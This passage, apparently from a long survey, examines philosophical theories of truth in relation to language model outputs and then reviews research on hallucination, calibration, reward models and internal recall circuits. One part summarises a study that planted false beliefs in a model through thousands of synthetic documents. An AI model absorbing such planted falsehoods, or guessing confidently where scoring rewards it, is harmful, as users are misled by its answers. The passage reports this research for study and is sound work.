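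A harder problem for Peirce is that some facts leave no evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on coherence gives the example "Jane Austen wrote ten sentences on November 17th, 1807". If a language model printed this, most of us would say it was either true or false, but no investigation will ever settle which. Pragmatists can reply that the objection assumes what it has to prove, that truth can go beyond all possible evidence. But then they have to accept that the sentence about Austen may be neither true nor false.

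This makes no difference in the case of Canberra, because the evidence is plentiful. Peirce also did not reject correspondence outright, but complained that it gave only a nominal definition of truth, cut off from experience and doubt. In his view, the scientific method is constrained by a world that doesn't depend on us, and inquiry converges on Canberra partly because parliament is there.

### No further property to locate

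Deflationists think that the search for the nature of truth is a mistake. Their central principle is the equivalence schema:

⟨*p*⟩ is true if and only if *p*.

Here ⟨*p*⟩ names a proposition or sentence. For the example, the schema gives "'Canberra is the capital of Australia' is true if and only if Canberra is the capital of Australia". A deflationist holds that this is all there is to say about the truth of the sentence, and that calling it true adds nothing to asserting it.

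The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997) compares "Caracas is the capital of Venezuela" with "The earth revolves around the sun". The political history of Venezuela explains why the first is true, and the physics of the solar system explains why the second is true. No deeper explanation covers both, just as none covers why chess and catch are both games. Two mammals, in contrast, are both mammals because they descend from the same family of creatures.

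So there is no general answer to where the difference between right and wrong outputs lies. For the sentences about Canberra and Sydney, it lies in Australian political history, and for "17 + 25 = 42", it lies in arithmetic. A deflationist would replace the search for truth inside the model with a more modest question: for which propositions *p* does some internal state vary with whether *p*?

Even if true statements share no underlying nature, as deflationists hold, a probe could still separate true from false statements on every subject. People can learn to recognise games, although games have no shared underlying nature. Statements that are true for unrelated reasons could likewise leave a common trace in a model, for instance because reliable authors tend to assert them. A deflationist would accept that this trace indicates truth but deny that it makes the statements true.

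Deflationists hold that truth has no nature and that the word "true" is useful because it lets us generalise. For example, we can say that everything in a chatbot's reply is true without repeating the reply. This stands in for "if it says that Canberra is the capital, then Canberra is the capital, and if it says that Sydney is large, then Sydney is large", and so on. "The model is right 90 per cent of the time" is a generalisation of the same kind.

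Many philosophers think truth explains more than deflationists allow. Travellers who follow true directions usually arrive, unlike those who follow false ones, and the truth of the directions seems to explain why. Deflationists reply that we can explain each journey without mentioning truth. For example, the traveller who went to Canberra saw parliament because parliament was in Canberra. Philosophers still debate whether a long list of such explanations leaves out something they have in common. If it does, that would favour a more substantial theory such as correspondence, but not one that places truth inside the model.

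### Tarski's schema and the limits of definition

The equivalence schema goes back to the logician Alfred Tarski, who used it as a test that any theory of truth should pass. An adequate theory of truth for a language must imply, for every sentence of that language, an instance of the T-schema:

"*φ*" is true if and only if *φ*.

Tarski is not usually classed as a deflationist, because he left room for a theory to include more than these instances. He also showed how a short definition could produce infinitely many of them. Take a toy language with two basic sentences, *C* for "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and *S* for "Sydney is the capital of Australia", together with "not" and "or". Four clauses are enough:

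- *C* is true if and only if Canberra is the capital of Australia.
- *S* is true if and only if Sydney is the capital of Australia.
- "not *A*" is true if and only if *A* is not true.
- "*A* or *B*" is true if and only if *A* is true or *B* is true.

We evaluate "not (*C* or *S*)" from the inside out. *C* is true, so "*C* or *S*" is true, so the whole sentence is false. A computer can apply the clauses for "not" and "or" to sentences of any length without knowing anything about Australia. But it first needs the values of *C* and *S*, which depend on which city is the capital. Roughly the same division between logic and facts applies to language models. A model could carry out all the logic internally and still be wrong because it started with the wrong value for *S*.

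Tarski also proved that some languages cannot define their own truth. The theorem applies to formal languages with a standard logic that are rich enough to express basic arithmetic, and which can therefore refer to their own sentences by number. Suppose such a language had a formula True(*x*) that held of exactly the numbers of its true sentences. Every instance of the T-schema would then hold, so for any sentence *φ* with the number ⌜*φ*⌝,

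True(⌜*φ*⌝) ↔ *φ*.

A standard construction produces a sentence *λ* that amounts to "the sentence with my number is not true":

*λ* ↔ ¬True(⌜*λ*⌝).

Putting *λ* into the first line gives True(⌜*λ*⌝) ↔ ¬True(⌜*λ*⌝), which is a contradiction, so no such formula exists. Tarski avoided this by defining truth for one language, the object language, in a richer one, the metalanguage.

The theorem rules out a formula that gets every sentence of a formal language right, including sentences about that formula. It does not rule out a truth detector inside a language model that works on a limited range of sentences, or that is right most of the time. Tarski thought his definition applied only to formal languages, because he considered natural languages too vague and unsystematic. The philosopher Donald Davidson later tried to extend the approach to natural languages.

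A probe does have one limitation of the same type. Suppose it classes every statement as true or false, and we give it "This probe will class this statement as false". If it classes the statement as false, the statement is true, and if it classes it as true, the statement is false, so the probe is wrong either way. This doesn't prevent it from classifying claims about capital cities.

### Truth that depends on the assessor or the subject

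Relativists about truth argue that some claims are true only relative to whoever assesses them. Wyatt and Lynch, in *From one to many*, illustrate the philosopher John MacFarlane's version with a beet named Charlie. "Charlie is tasty" is true relative to someone who likes beets and false relative to someone who finds them disgusting. If Sarah likes beets and calls Charlie tasty, you may disagree and still think she was right to say it by her own standards. You would not react this way if she said tables aren't solid.

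MacFarlane is therefore a relativist about only some sentences. Sentences built only from words such as "solid", "molecule" and "sixteen" have an absolute truth value. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" presumably belongs with them, whereas "Canberra is a more pleasant city than Sydney" is like the Charlie example. A model that outputs the sentence about pleasantness may be right for one reader and wrong for another.

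Pluralists such as Michael Lynch and Crispin Wright think that claims on different subjects can be true in different ways. A claim about a physical object might be true because it corresponds to reality, and a moral claim because it would survive any amount of further scrutiny. If so, the difference between right and wrong outputs may lie in different places for different subjects. But it isn't obvious which kind of truth a mixed claim would have, such as "Canberra is the capital, and moving there to avoid your family is wrong". Moderate pluralists can answer that all true claims also share a thin, general property of truth.

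### Two senses of "in the observer"

The claim that the difference is only in the observer can mean that observers label the answers. A model gives "Canberra" and "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, and a person or program checks each against an atlas and labels it right or wrong. The label comes from the observer in this sense, which is consistent with every theory of truth.

It can also make the much stronger claim that the observer's verdict makes an answer right or wrong. On this view, if a user who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia marks "Canberra" as an error, it becomes an error. An observer could therefore never mislabel an answer.

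We can see what a theory implies by changing one thing at a time. The table shows whether "Canberra is the capital of Australia" would be false in three imagined cases.

| Theory | The model's weights were different, but it printed the same sentence | One reader judged the sentence false | Australia had moved its capital to Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | No | No | Yes |
| Coherence with the model's own beliefs | Yes, if its beliefs no longer fitted the sentence | No | Not unless its beliefs changed too |
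| Coherence with what most people believe | No | No | Not unless their beliefs changed too |
| Pragmatism (Peirce) | No | No | Yes |
| Deflationism | No | No | Yes |

No single reader can make the sentence false under any of these theories. Its truth depends on what is inside the model only if truth is coherence with the model's own beliefs. According to the other theories, the difference between a right and a wrong answer lies in Australia, in a community's beliefs, or in what inquiry would find.

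Canberra is the capital only because people treat it as the capital, so this truth does depend on human attitudes. The correspondence theory can accept that, because it allows for facts that depend on minds. But the attitudes that matter are those of the people who make and apply Australia's laws, not those of the people who grade a chatbot's answers. If every user of a chatbot came to believe that Sydney was the capital, parliament would still meet in Canberra.

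Occasionally, what makes an answer true or false is a fact about the observer. "You will find this answer helpful" is true or false because of the user's reaction, just as "I have 32 layers" is true or false because of the model's design. If MacFarlane is right, the truth of claims about taste similarly depends on the observer's taste. Even in these cases, a user can mislabel the answer by clicking the wrong button, because its truth depends on their reaction or taste rather than the label they give it.

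An output's meaning may also depend on observers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. On their view, the printed sentence about Canberra has no literal meaning, so it makes no claim that could be true. They accept that people can still gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, by reading such outputs. A reader who took "capital" to mean "largest city" would gain a true belief even from the sentence about Sydney, though the belief would be true because of Sydney's size.

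### Correctness relative to a domain

In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) argues that correctness is always relative to a domain. The equation 1 + 1 = 0 is wrong in everyday arithmetic but correct in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1. A diagnosis is correct relative to the patient's condition, and a conversational reply is correct relative to an evaluator's judgment. Choi concludes that creativity and hallucination are the same capacity to generate outputs, judged by different evaluators.

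Of these examples, only the conversational reply depends on an evaluator. The choice of number system, like the choice of base for 17 + 25, only settles what the symbols mean. The patient's condition is part of the world, and a doctor who misjudges it is wrong. So correctness may always be relative to a domain but not always to an observer. Somebody has to decide whether "Canberra is the capital" is a claim about Australia today, about Australia in 1920, or about a novel in which the government sits in Sydney, but after deciding, they can still be mistaken about whether the claim is true.

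Tests for hallucination often depend on such a choice. *HalluWorld* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which the researchers specify a reference world and how much of it the model can observe. In one example, a software agent looks for a configuration file. The agent may answer correctly when it can see the whole directory, invent a path when it sees only part, and invent a different path when an old log conflicts with what it can see. The researchers chose the task, but in each case the answer is right only if the file is where the agent says it is.

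*A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, on which this benchmark is based, is less clear about the observer's role. It says all hallucinations share a mismatch between the output and "what we view as true", but it defines the reference world as a representation of "what is objectively true in a given context". For Canberra the two are the same. When the people who build a test are mistaken, the two differ, and a model loses marks for giving the true answer.

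### When human feedback sets the standard

Arai and Tsugawa make the most thorough case for placing truth in the observer. They start from the philosopher Robert Brandom, who explains meaning through the rules that speakers hold one another to, not through a link between words and things. They point out that a text-only model has contact with the world only through its training text, human feedback and prompts, all of which people can alter at will. Because they see no guarantee that the model's sentences represent the world, they propose a consensus theory of truth for chatbots, in which exchanges between models and people, above all feedback, determine what counts as correct.

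The mathematics of feedback makes this more plausible than it may sound. In a common method, people compare two answers to a prompt and choose the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred answer a higher score. For a prompt *x*, a preferred answer *y*<sub>w</sub> and a rejected answer *y*<sub>l</sub>, training tries to reduce

loss = −ln σ(*r*(*x*, *y*<sub>w</sub>) − *r*(*x*, *y*<sub>l</sub>)),

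where *r* is the score and σ is the same function as in the probe's formula. Suppose the raters wrongly prefer "Sydney" to "Canberra". If the reward model scores Sydney one point higher, the loss is 0.31. If it scores Canberra one point higher, the loss is 1.31. Training therefore pushes the score for Sydney up, and developers then adjust the language model to produce answers with high scores. Australia appears nowhere in the formula and can affect the result only through what the raters believe.

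But we would naturally say that the raters in this case have taught the model a falsehood. If their preferences made answers correct, what they taught would not be false. Brandom himself distinguishes what people do from what it would be correct to do, and Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge that this makes it hard to reduce norms to behaviour. Their argument from tampering also supports less than they need. That people could alter the training text shows that a model's connection to the world is fragile, not that there is no connection.

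A defender could say that correctness depends on what raters would agree on if they were careful and well informed. This avoids the problem with Sydney, because well-informed raters would choose Canberra. But they would choose it after finding out where Australia's government sits, which makes the theory very similar to Peirce's.

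## How training connects a model to the facts, and where the connection fails

If a language model has no search tool, only the text in its training data and the grades its answers received during later training can connect it to the facts.

### Text and grades

Albert Einstein's birthday was 14 March. Officials recorded the date, biographers copied it, and many web pages now repeat it. In pretraining, the first stage of training, an algorithm runs the model on passages of such text and adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

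*L*(*p̂*) = average of −ln *p̂*(*x*) over texts *x* drawn from *p*.

Here *p* is the distribution the training text comes from, and *p̂*(*x*) is the probability the model gives to the text *x*. If the model gives "14 March" a probability of 0.1 where the text has that date, the date adds 2.30 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9 it adds only 0.11, so training pushes the probability up. Einstein's birth affects the loss only through what people wrote about it, so if every biographer had written 15 March, training would have pushed the model towards 15 March.

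Grades give the world a second way in. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, for instance, a 2026 paper on training models to be well calibrated, draws several answers to each question and scores each one as

*Q<sub>j</sub>* = *J*(*Y<sub>j</sub>*, *Y*\*),

where *Y<sub>j</sub>* is the model's answer, *Y*\* is a reference answer, and *J* is a judge, such as a text-matching rule or another language model. Somebody had to supply the reference answer, and the judge can misapply it. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compared automated labels with human ones and found that they agreed much less than two human annotators did. Some automated methods marked correct answers as hallucinations because they included true details missing from the reference. Training on such labels would penalise a model for telling the truth.

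### Is it valid?

Kalai and colleagues assume that all the training text is true, which rules out false text as a source of the model's errors. They divide a finite set of plausible strings into valid strings, *V*, and errors, *E*. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to strings in *E*.

Some models never err, such as one that always prints "I don't know", so the analysis has to show why training doesn't lead to one of those. It does this by comparing writing with a classification test called "Is-It-Valid". Half of the strings in the test come from the training distribution and are valid, and the other half are errors chosen uniformly at random. Any language model can serve as a classifier by counting a string as valid if its probability is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. If err<sub>iiv</sub> is the share of the test it gets wrong, then

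err ≥ 2 · err<sub>iiv</sub> − |*V*| / |*E*| − *δ*, with *δ* = |*p̂*(*A*) − *p*(*A*)|.

Here *A* is the set of strings above the threshold, and *δ* is the gap between the probability the model gives this set and its probability in the training distribution.

Suppose the plausible strings each give one of 100 people a birthday in a 365-day year, and people write about all 100 equally often. Then 100 strings are valid and 36,400 are errors. Partway through training, the model has learned 80 of the birthdays, and the other 20 have not yet appeared. It gives each known birthday a probability of 1 per cent. For each of the other 20 people, it spreads 1 per cent evenly over the 365 dates, or 0.0000274 per date, just below the threshold of 0.0000275.

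As a classifier, the model therefore rejects the 20 correct dates it has not seen. These make up a fifth of the valid half of the test, so err<sub>iiv</sub> is 0.10. The ratio |*V*|/|*E*| is 0.003, and *δ* is 0 because the known birthdays have a probability of 80 per cent in both the model and the text. The inequality gives an error rate of at least 0.197. Calculating the rate directly gives 0.199, because the model writes about an unknown birthday 20 per cent of the time and is wrong on 364 of 365 dates.

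### Why training favours guessing

The model in this example could avoid every error by writing only about the 80 people whose birthdays it has learned. Then *δ* would be 0.2, and the inequality would no longer require any errors. But training on new text works against this. Suppose the model gave the known birthdays 90 per cent of its probability, although they make up only 80 per cent of the text. The part of the loss that depends on this split would be

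−0.8 ln 0.9 − 0.2 ln 0.1 = 0.545.

With 80 per cent on the known birthdays it would be 0.500. Training therefore moves probability towards birthdays the model can only guess.

In general, *δ* is how steeply the loss changes when we scale all the probabilities above the threshold up or down together. If *δ* isn't zero, some rescaling would reduce the loss, so a model flexible enough to learn that rescaling should end up with a small *δ*. A small *δ* is a weak form of calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy.

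Calibration can also make a model's uncertainty informative. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They compared the share of samples in the largest group with how often that group's answer was right. In models with only pretraining, the two matched well when the model answered in a word or a sentence. Calibration was unreliable after instruction tuning with reinforcement learning, and when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

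The proposed explanation is that a model 70 per cent confident on a set of questions but right on only 60 per cent could reduce its loss by lowering its confidence on the whole set. To do so, it needs information, before it starts writing, about how its probability is divided among possible answers, but not about which answer is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues prove parts of this account and support the rest with experiments. If the account is right, pretraining can produce an indicator of correctness even though the loss has no term for correctness.

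### Facts that appear once

In the birthday example, a fifth of the facts were missing by assumption. For real text, Kalai and colleagues estimate the missing share from facts that appear exactly once, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If one in five of a birdwatcher's sightings is of a species seen only once, about one in five future sightings will be of a new species. Likewise, if many birthdays appear only once in the training text, many more probably don't appear at all.

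Let sr be the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, *N*. For arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern that would let a model infer them, the bound with at least 99 per cent probability is

err ≥ sr − 2 / min|*E<sub>c</sub>*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*) / √*N* − *δ*,

where |*E<sub>c</sub>*| is the number of wrong answers to question *c*. For birthdays it is 364. If sr is 0.20 and *δ* is 0, the bound is about 0.08 with a million training examples and 0.18 with a hundred million. The usual summary, that a model should hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of birthdays if 20 per cent appear once, is therefore the limit for very large datasets.

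Capitals appear often, so the bound barely constrains errors about them, and models rarely get them wrong. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on simple models that predict each item from the one before, using facts about films. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50 per cent. The slower rise in hallucination is consistent with the bound, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration rose too. In some settings, repeating as little as 5 per cent of the training examples reduced hallucination by up to 40 per cent, because it made the models overconfident about facts they had learned well.

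Rarity doesn't explain every error. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that publications usually appear in many places, yet models are notorious for inventing references. They suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database. Models can also miscount letters even when they have the necessary information. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", while a related model that spelled the word out counted one.

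Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing, but many tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else. A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right then scores 0.1 points on average, which is better than the zero for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. At a threshold of 0.75 the deduction is 3 points, so a guess with a 60 per cent chance of being right loses 0.6 points on average and the model does better to abstain.

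### Who divides the strings

The loss contains no term for valid texts (*V*) or errors (*E*). Kalai and colleagues make that division themselves, and their proof works for any division that counts all the training text as valid. If every training text gave Einstein's birthday as 15 March, we could put that date in *V* and the real one in *E*, and the inequality would still hold. The theorem therefore bounds how often a model departs from a standard that comes from outside the model.

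Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, prove a related result about a detector that sees an endless list of true statements and must eventually decide whether a model ever produces a false one. For most collections of possible worlds, no method always succeeds. If the model produces a statement that is not yet on the list, the statement may be false, or it may appear later. If the detector also sees false statements labelled as false, a method that always succeeds exists for every countable collection. The impossibility result rules out only guaranteed success from true statements alone, so a detector could still be usually right.

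### Two corpora

Suppose a bridge opened in 1931, and corpus A gives that date in a thousand places. Corpus B is identical except that it gives the date as 1913 each time. We train the same network on each corpus. When the first model gives "1931" a probability of 0.99, each mention adds 0.01 to its loss, and the second model gets the same loss for giving "1913" a probability of 0.99. Nothing in training would therefore make the second model less confident. Any signs of a well-supported fact that a probe detects in the first model could also be present in the second.

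Other passages may conflict with the false date. Suppose both corpora include a 1925 newspaper report that the town still has no bridge, which fits 1931 but conflicts with 1913. The second network might learn the false date as an exception to what it has learned about bridges, and might give inconsistent answers about how people crossed the river in 1920. Such a conflict would be evidence of a mistake, but it would not show whether the date or the newspaper was wrong. If someone also rewrote every connected passage to fit 1913, no training method that used only the text could recover the real date.

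In a related experiment, *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) trained models on a corpus in which each of 5,000 mathematics problems appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The score was the correct solution's share of the probability, measured against every error the generator could have produced, so a model that merely copied frequencies would score 50 per cent. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59 per cent, while smaller models did not favour correct solutions. When the errors all followed one false rule, the 86-million-parameter model scored 48.8 per cent, falling slightly below 50 because of the length of the solutions. Models with up to 3 billion parameters showed the same contrast between random and rule-based errors.

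In these experiments, the model did not reliably prefer correct solutions to consistently false ones, and it could come to prefer the false ones when they were more frequent. When the false rule supplied 60 per cent of the solutions, the model preferred the false solution in 72 per cent of pairs. The one exception was a false rule that altered only the first multiplication and left the rest of the working intact. This rule did less well against the correct one, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

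True statements have another advantage that doesn't depend on any preference for truth. People who know a date agree on it, whereas people who guess tend to give different dates. Suppose half of the mentions are right and the other half are spread evenly over ten wrong dates. A model that copies these frequencies gives the right date a probability of 50 per cent and each wrong date 5 per cent, so greedy decoding outputs the right date. But people who share a misconception repeat the same error. *Language Without Propositions* (2026) cites evidence that the myth that humans use only 10 per cent of their brains appears in text much more often than the correct claim.

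Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how well a model's existing knowledge resists a new falsehood. For each false claim, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents supporting it, mixed with ordinary web text. Plausible claims, such as the claim that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022, generally survived challenges from a second model. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were more fragile. After training on documents about an inverse cube law of gravity, the model used the false law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Checking a claim against other facts can therefore expose a falsehood, but mainly when the falsehood conflicts with much of what the model has already learned.

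### From "not trained on truth" to "cannot track truth"

*Incentives or Ontology?*, published in December 2025 as a rebuttal to Kalai and colleagues, argues that better grading cannot solve the problem of hallucination, because the network still learns only to fit text. Where the training text is sparse, the network finds only a weaker pattern and completes it anyway. According to the paper, nothing inside a transformer corresponds to "I don't know", so a reward for abstaining has no internal state to reinforce.

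If Einstein had been born on a different day, his biographies would have been different, and so would the weights of a model trained on them. Training can therefore make a network sensitive to facts that don't appear in the loss. The loss treats 14 March and 15 March alike, but concluding from this that a model "cannot track truth" assumes that training can make it sensitive only to what appears in the loss.

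A defender could reply that this only shows how a model tracks particular facts, not how it could separate true statements from false ones in general. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, describe one way that text prediction could produce such a separation. Their artificial texts each contain two claims, such as a person's nationality and a country's capital. With probability *ρ* both claims are correct, and otherwise both are random. A network that detects an error in the first claim can therefore predict the second one better. If there are very many possible answers, the reduction in loss is

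*H*(*ρ*) = −*ρ* log<sub>2</sub> *ρ* − (1 − *ρ*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *ρ*),

which is 1 bit when half the texts are true and 0.08 bits when 99 per cent are. Even at 99 per cent, small transformers trained on these texts learned the distinction. They memorised the correct answers within about 1,000 batches of training, and after about 7,500 a linear probe could separate true texts from false ones. When every text was true, the separation did not appear.

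This shows that text prediction can produce an internal difference between true and false statements, but it is less certain whether it explains what happens in large models. Ravfogel and colleagues found that events labelled "certain-false" cluster in news articles, but such labels normally mark events that an article says did not happen, so an accurate report of a cancelled match would contain one. In a more direct test, they found that Llama-3-8B gave the correct ending of a sentence about 4.5 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones.

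The claim that nothing inside a model corresponds to ignorance also fits poorly with the calibration results. *Incentives or Ontology?* would describe the probabilities in those results as measures of statistical density, not knowledge. That may be right, but density can still indicate correctness, and a model could learn to abstain when density is low. The paper itself accepts that models can learn abstention as a pattern of words triggered by cues in the context.

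Its experimental evidence comes from a "Licensing Oracle", a program that checks a model's claims against a structured database and blocks any it cannot confirm. On questions about American rivers and about philosophers, it approved no false answers. This is good evidence that external checks work, but the model may still contain information about which of its answers are right. The oracle, too, is connected to the rivers through people who measured them and recorded the results. If its database listed 1913 as the year the bridge opened, the oracle would approve that answer.

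## What differs inside the model between recalling a fact and guessing

When a language model names someone's father, it may be recalling a name it learned in training or guessing a name that would suit almost anyone. Researchers have found large internal differences between the two. But a model can also recall something false, and its hidden states then look much the same as when it recalls something true.

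### How a model recalls a fact

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how two early models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, completed prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". This prompt contains a subject (Beats Music) and a relation (is owned by), and the model has to supply an attribute (Apple). The team used about 1,200 prompts for each model and found three steps in how the models retrieved the attribute.

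First, the hidden state at the last token of the subject accumulates information about the subject, mostly in the early layers. The team showed this by converting that hidden state into scores for words, as the model does with its final hidden state. For "Iron Man", the highest-scoring words included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". The share of the top 50 words that also appear in Wikipedia passages about the subject peaked at nearly half. Switching off the early multi-layer perceptrons in GPT-2 cut this share by about 88 per cent, so most of the information evidently comes from their weights.

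Second, information about the relation moves to the last token of the prompt. Third, attention at the last token uses the relation to extract the matching attribute from the subject's hidden state. The team worked out this order by stopping the last token from drawing on earlier ones, a few layers at a time. Blocking access to the relation lowered the probability of the right answer by 35 to 45 per cent, and blocking access to the subject, in somewhat later layers, lowered it by up to 60 per cent.

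Extraction selects the answer from many candidates. In the subject's hidden state, the eventual answer ranked about 1,000th among all words on average, and attention moved it to first place. The team observed this extraction in about 70 per cent of prompts.

Later papers often shorten the account to say that the early layers enrich the subject, attention in the middle layers carries the result to the last token, and the upper layers extract the attribute. Geva and colleagues included only prompts that the models completed correctly, so their results don't show whether the models produce wrong answers in the same way.

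### Errors that depend on the subject

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* extends this analysis to wrong answers. The study gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 prompts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth, and compared the answers with Wikidata.

One paper divides errors into two kinds by how strongly the answer depends on the subject. A model asked to name an obscure footballer's father might answer "John" simply because John is a common name, which the paper calls an unassociated hallucination. If asked to name a famous actor's father, the model might give the name of the actor's brother because many articles mention the brothers together, which the paper calls an associated hallucination.

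To tell them apart, the researchers ran each prompt again with attention to the subject's tokens blocked, and measured how much the next-token distribution changed. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If token *i* has probability *p<sub>i</sub>* in the first run and *q<sub>i</sub>* in the second, and *m<sub>i</sub>* is the average of the two, then

JS = ½ Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>* ln(*p<sub>i</sub>* / *m<sub>i</sub>*) + ½ Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *q<sub>i</sub>* ln(*q<sub>i</sub>* / *m<sub>i</sub>*).

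Suppose the model gives "John" a probability of 0.90 and "Peter" 0.10. If blocking the subject changes these to 0.50 and 0.50, the divergence is 0.10. If they change only to 0.88 and 0.12, the divergence is about 0.0005, and the answer hardly depends on whose father the prompt asks about.

The researchers set the cut-off at the average divergence for correct answers. They counted errors above it as associated and the rest as unassociated. Llama-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors.

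The hidden states for associated errors closely resembled those for correct answers. The researchers compared hidden states at the last token by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In the early layers, the similarity within each group was about 0.9. By layer 25 it had fallen to about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors, because the last token had received information about the subject of each prompt, and the subjects were different people. Among unassociated errors it was still about 0.5, because less information about the subject had reached the last token and the prompts shared much of their wording.

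Associated errors also tend to be about famous people. The researchers sorted the subjects into three groups by how often people view their Wikipedia pages. In the least-viewed group, 5 per cent of Llama's answers were correct, 1 per cent were associated errors and 94 per cent were unassociated errors. In the most-viewed group, the figures were 52, 14 and 34 per cent.

The study then tested several ways of detecting errors, using 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one kind for training, and 200 of each for testing. The table gives the AUROC for Llama-3-8B.

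| What the detector uses | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The last row uses only page views, which come from outside the model. They separate unassociated errors from correct answers almost as well as the probes do. Much of the probes' success on these errors may therefore come from detecting obscure people.

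A detector's overall score therefore depends on the mix of errors in the test. For a fixed detector, the AUROC on a mixture is the weighted average of its AUROCs on each kind of error. A detector that scored 0.93 on unassociated errors and 0.69 on associated ones would score 0.81 on an even mixture, and the average would hide its weakness on famous people.

The researchers also tried to train Llama to decline instead of making these errors. They paired 1,000 prompts that had led to unassociated errors with refusals, and kept the original answers to 1,000 prompts that it had answered correctly. It then declined 82 per cent of new prompts that had led to unassociated errors. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it declined only 33 per cent of new prompts that had led to such errors. The model trained on unassociated errors declined 28 per cent of the prompts that had led to associated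 errors and 29.5 per cent of those it had answered correctly, so it hardly distinguished between the two.

The hidden states for associated errors resemble those for correct answers, while the hidden states for unassociated errors differ from both. If hidden states mainly reflected truth, the two kinds of error should resemble each other and differ from correct answers. The paper concludes that hidden states mainly show whether the model is recalling something it has learned about the subject. Recall is a good indicator of correctness when most errors come from missing knowledge, but a poor one when the model has learned a misleading association.

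### How much the labels decide

Attention to the subject was bound to look important for associated errors, because the researchers classed an error as associated when blocking that attention changed the output a great deal. The paper acknowledges this, but reports that corrupting the hidden states at the subject or at the last token, a test not used in the labelling, also had strong effects on both correct answers and associated errors.

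This reply is only partly convincing. Attention is the only way for information about the subject to reach the last token. If an answer changes when we block that path, it will usually also change when we corrupt the information passing along it, so the additional tests are not fully independent of the first.

The probes provide better evidence. The researchers selected associated errors for one similarity to correct answers, their dependence on the subject. If the hidden state at the last token had also contained a strong signal of truth, the probe could have used it. The probe detected only a weak signal, with an AUROC of 0.69 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72). That is still clearly better than chance, so these hidden states don't reflect recall alone. The probe also read only the final layer, and a signal might be stronger in earlier ones.

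The labels can also be wrong. Software first compared the name in each answer with the one in Wikidata, and a second language model judged the mismatches. Suppose someone married twice, Wikidata lists only the second spouse, and the model names the first. The answer is right, but the procedure could mark it wrong. The answer would then probably count as an associated error, since it depends strongly on the subject. Such mistakes would make associated errors look more like correct answers than they are and move the AUROC towards 0.5.

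The paper's introduction labels a false statement as correct. Its example of a correct output is that Barack Obama "studied in the city of Chicago", which it contrasts with the false claim that he was born there. Obama went to school in Jakarta and Honolulu, and then studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts. He worked as a community organiser in Chicago and later taught law there. By the paper's definitions, a model that said he studied in Chicago because of his strong association with the city would have produced an associated hallucination.

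The slip doesn't affect the paper's measurements, because none of its test questions were about where people studied. But it is a clear example of an observer mislabelling an answer. It also suggests that people overlook such errors because the association that leads a model to print "Chicago" can make the sentence look right to them too.

### Recognising a name

Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the Dallas example, also studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer questions about people it has no information on. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* quotes their explanation that the model has "default" circuits that cause it to decline. Features that respond to familiar names suppress these circuits. The name Michael Jordan activates these features, so the model answers a question about his sport.

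When the model did not recognise a name, these features were inactive and it declined to answer. When the team switched them on, the model invented an answer.

Claude seems to have given a false answer about Andrej Karpathy's papers because it recognised his name, although it did not know which papers he had written. Several of the features that were active for Jordan were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. When the team suppressed these features strongly enough, the features for declining became more active and the model refused to answer.

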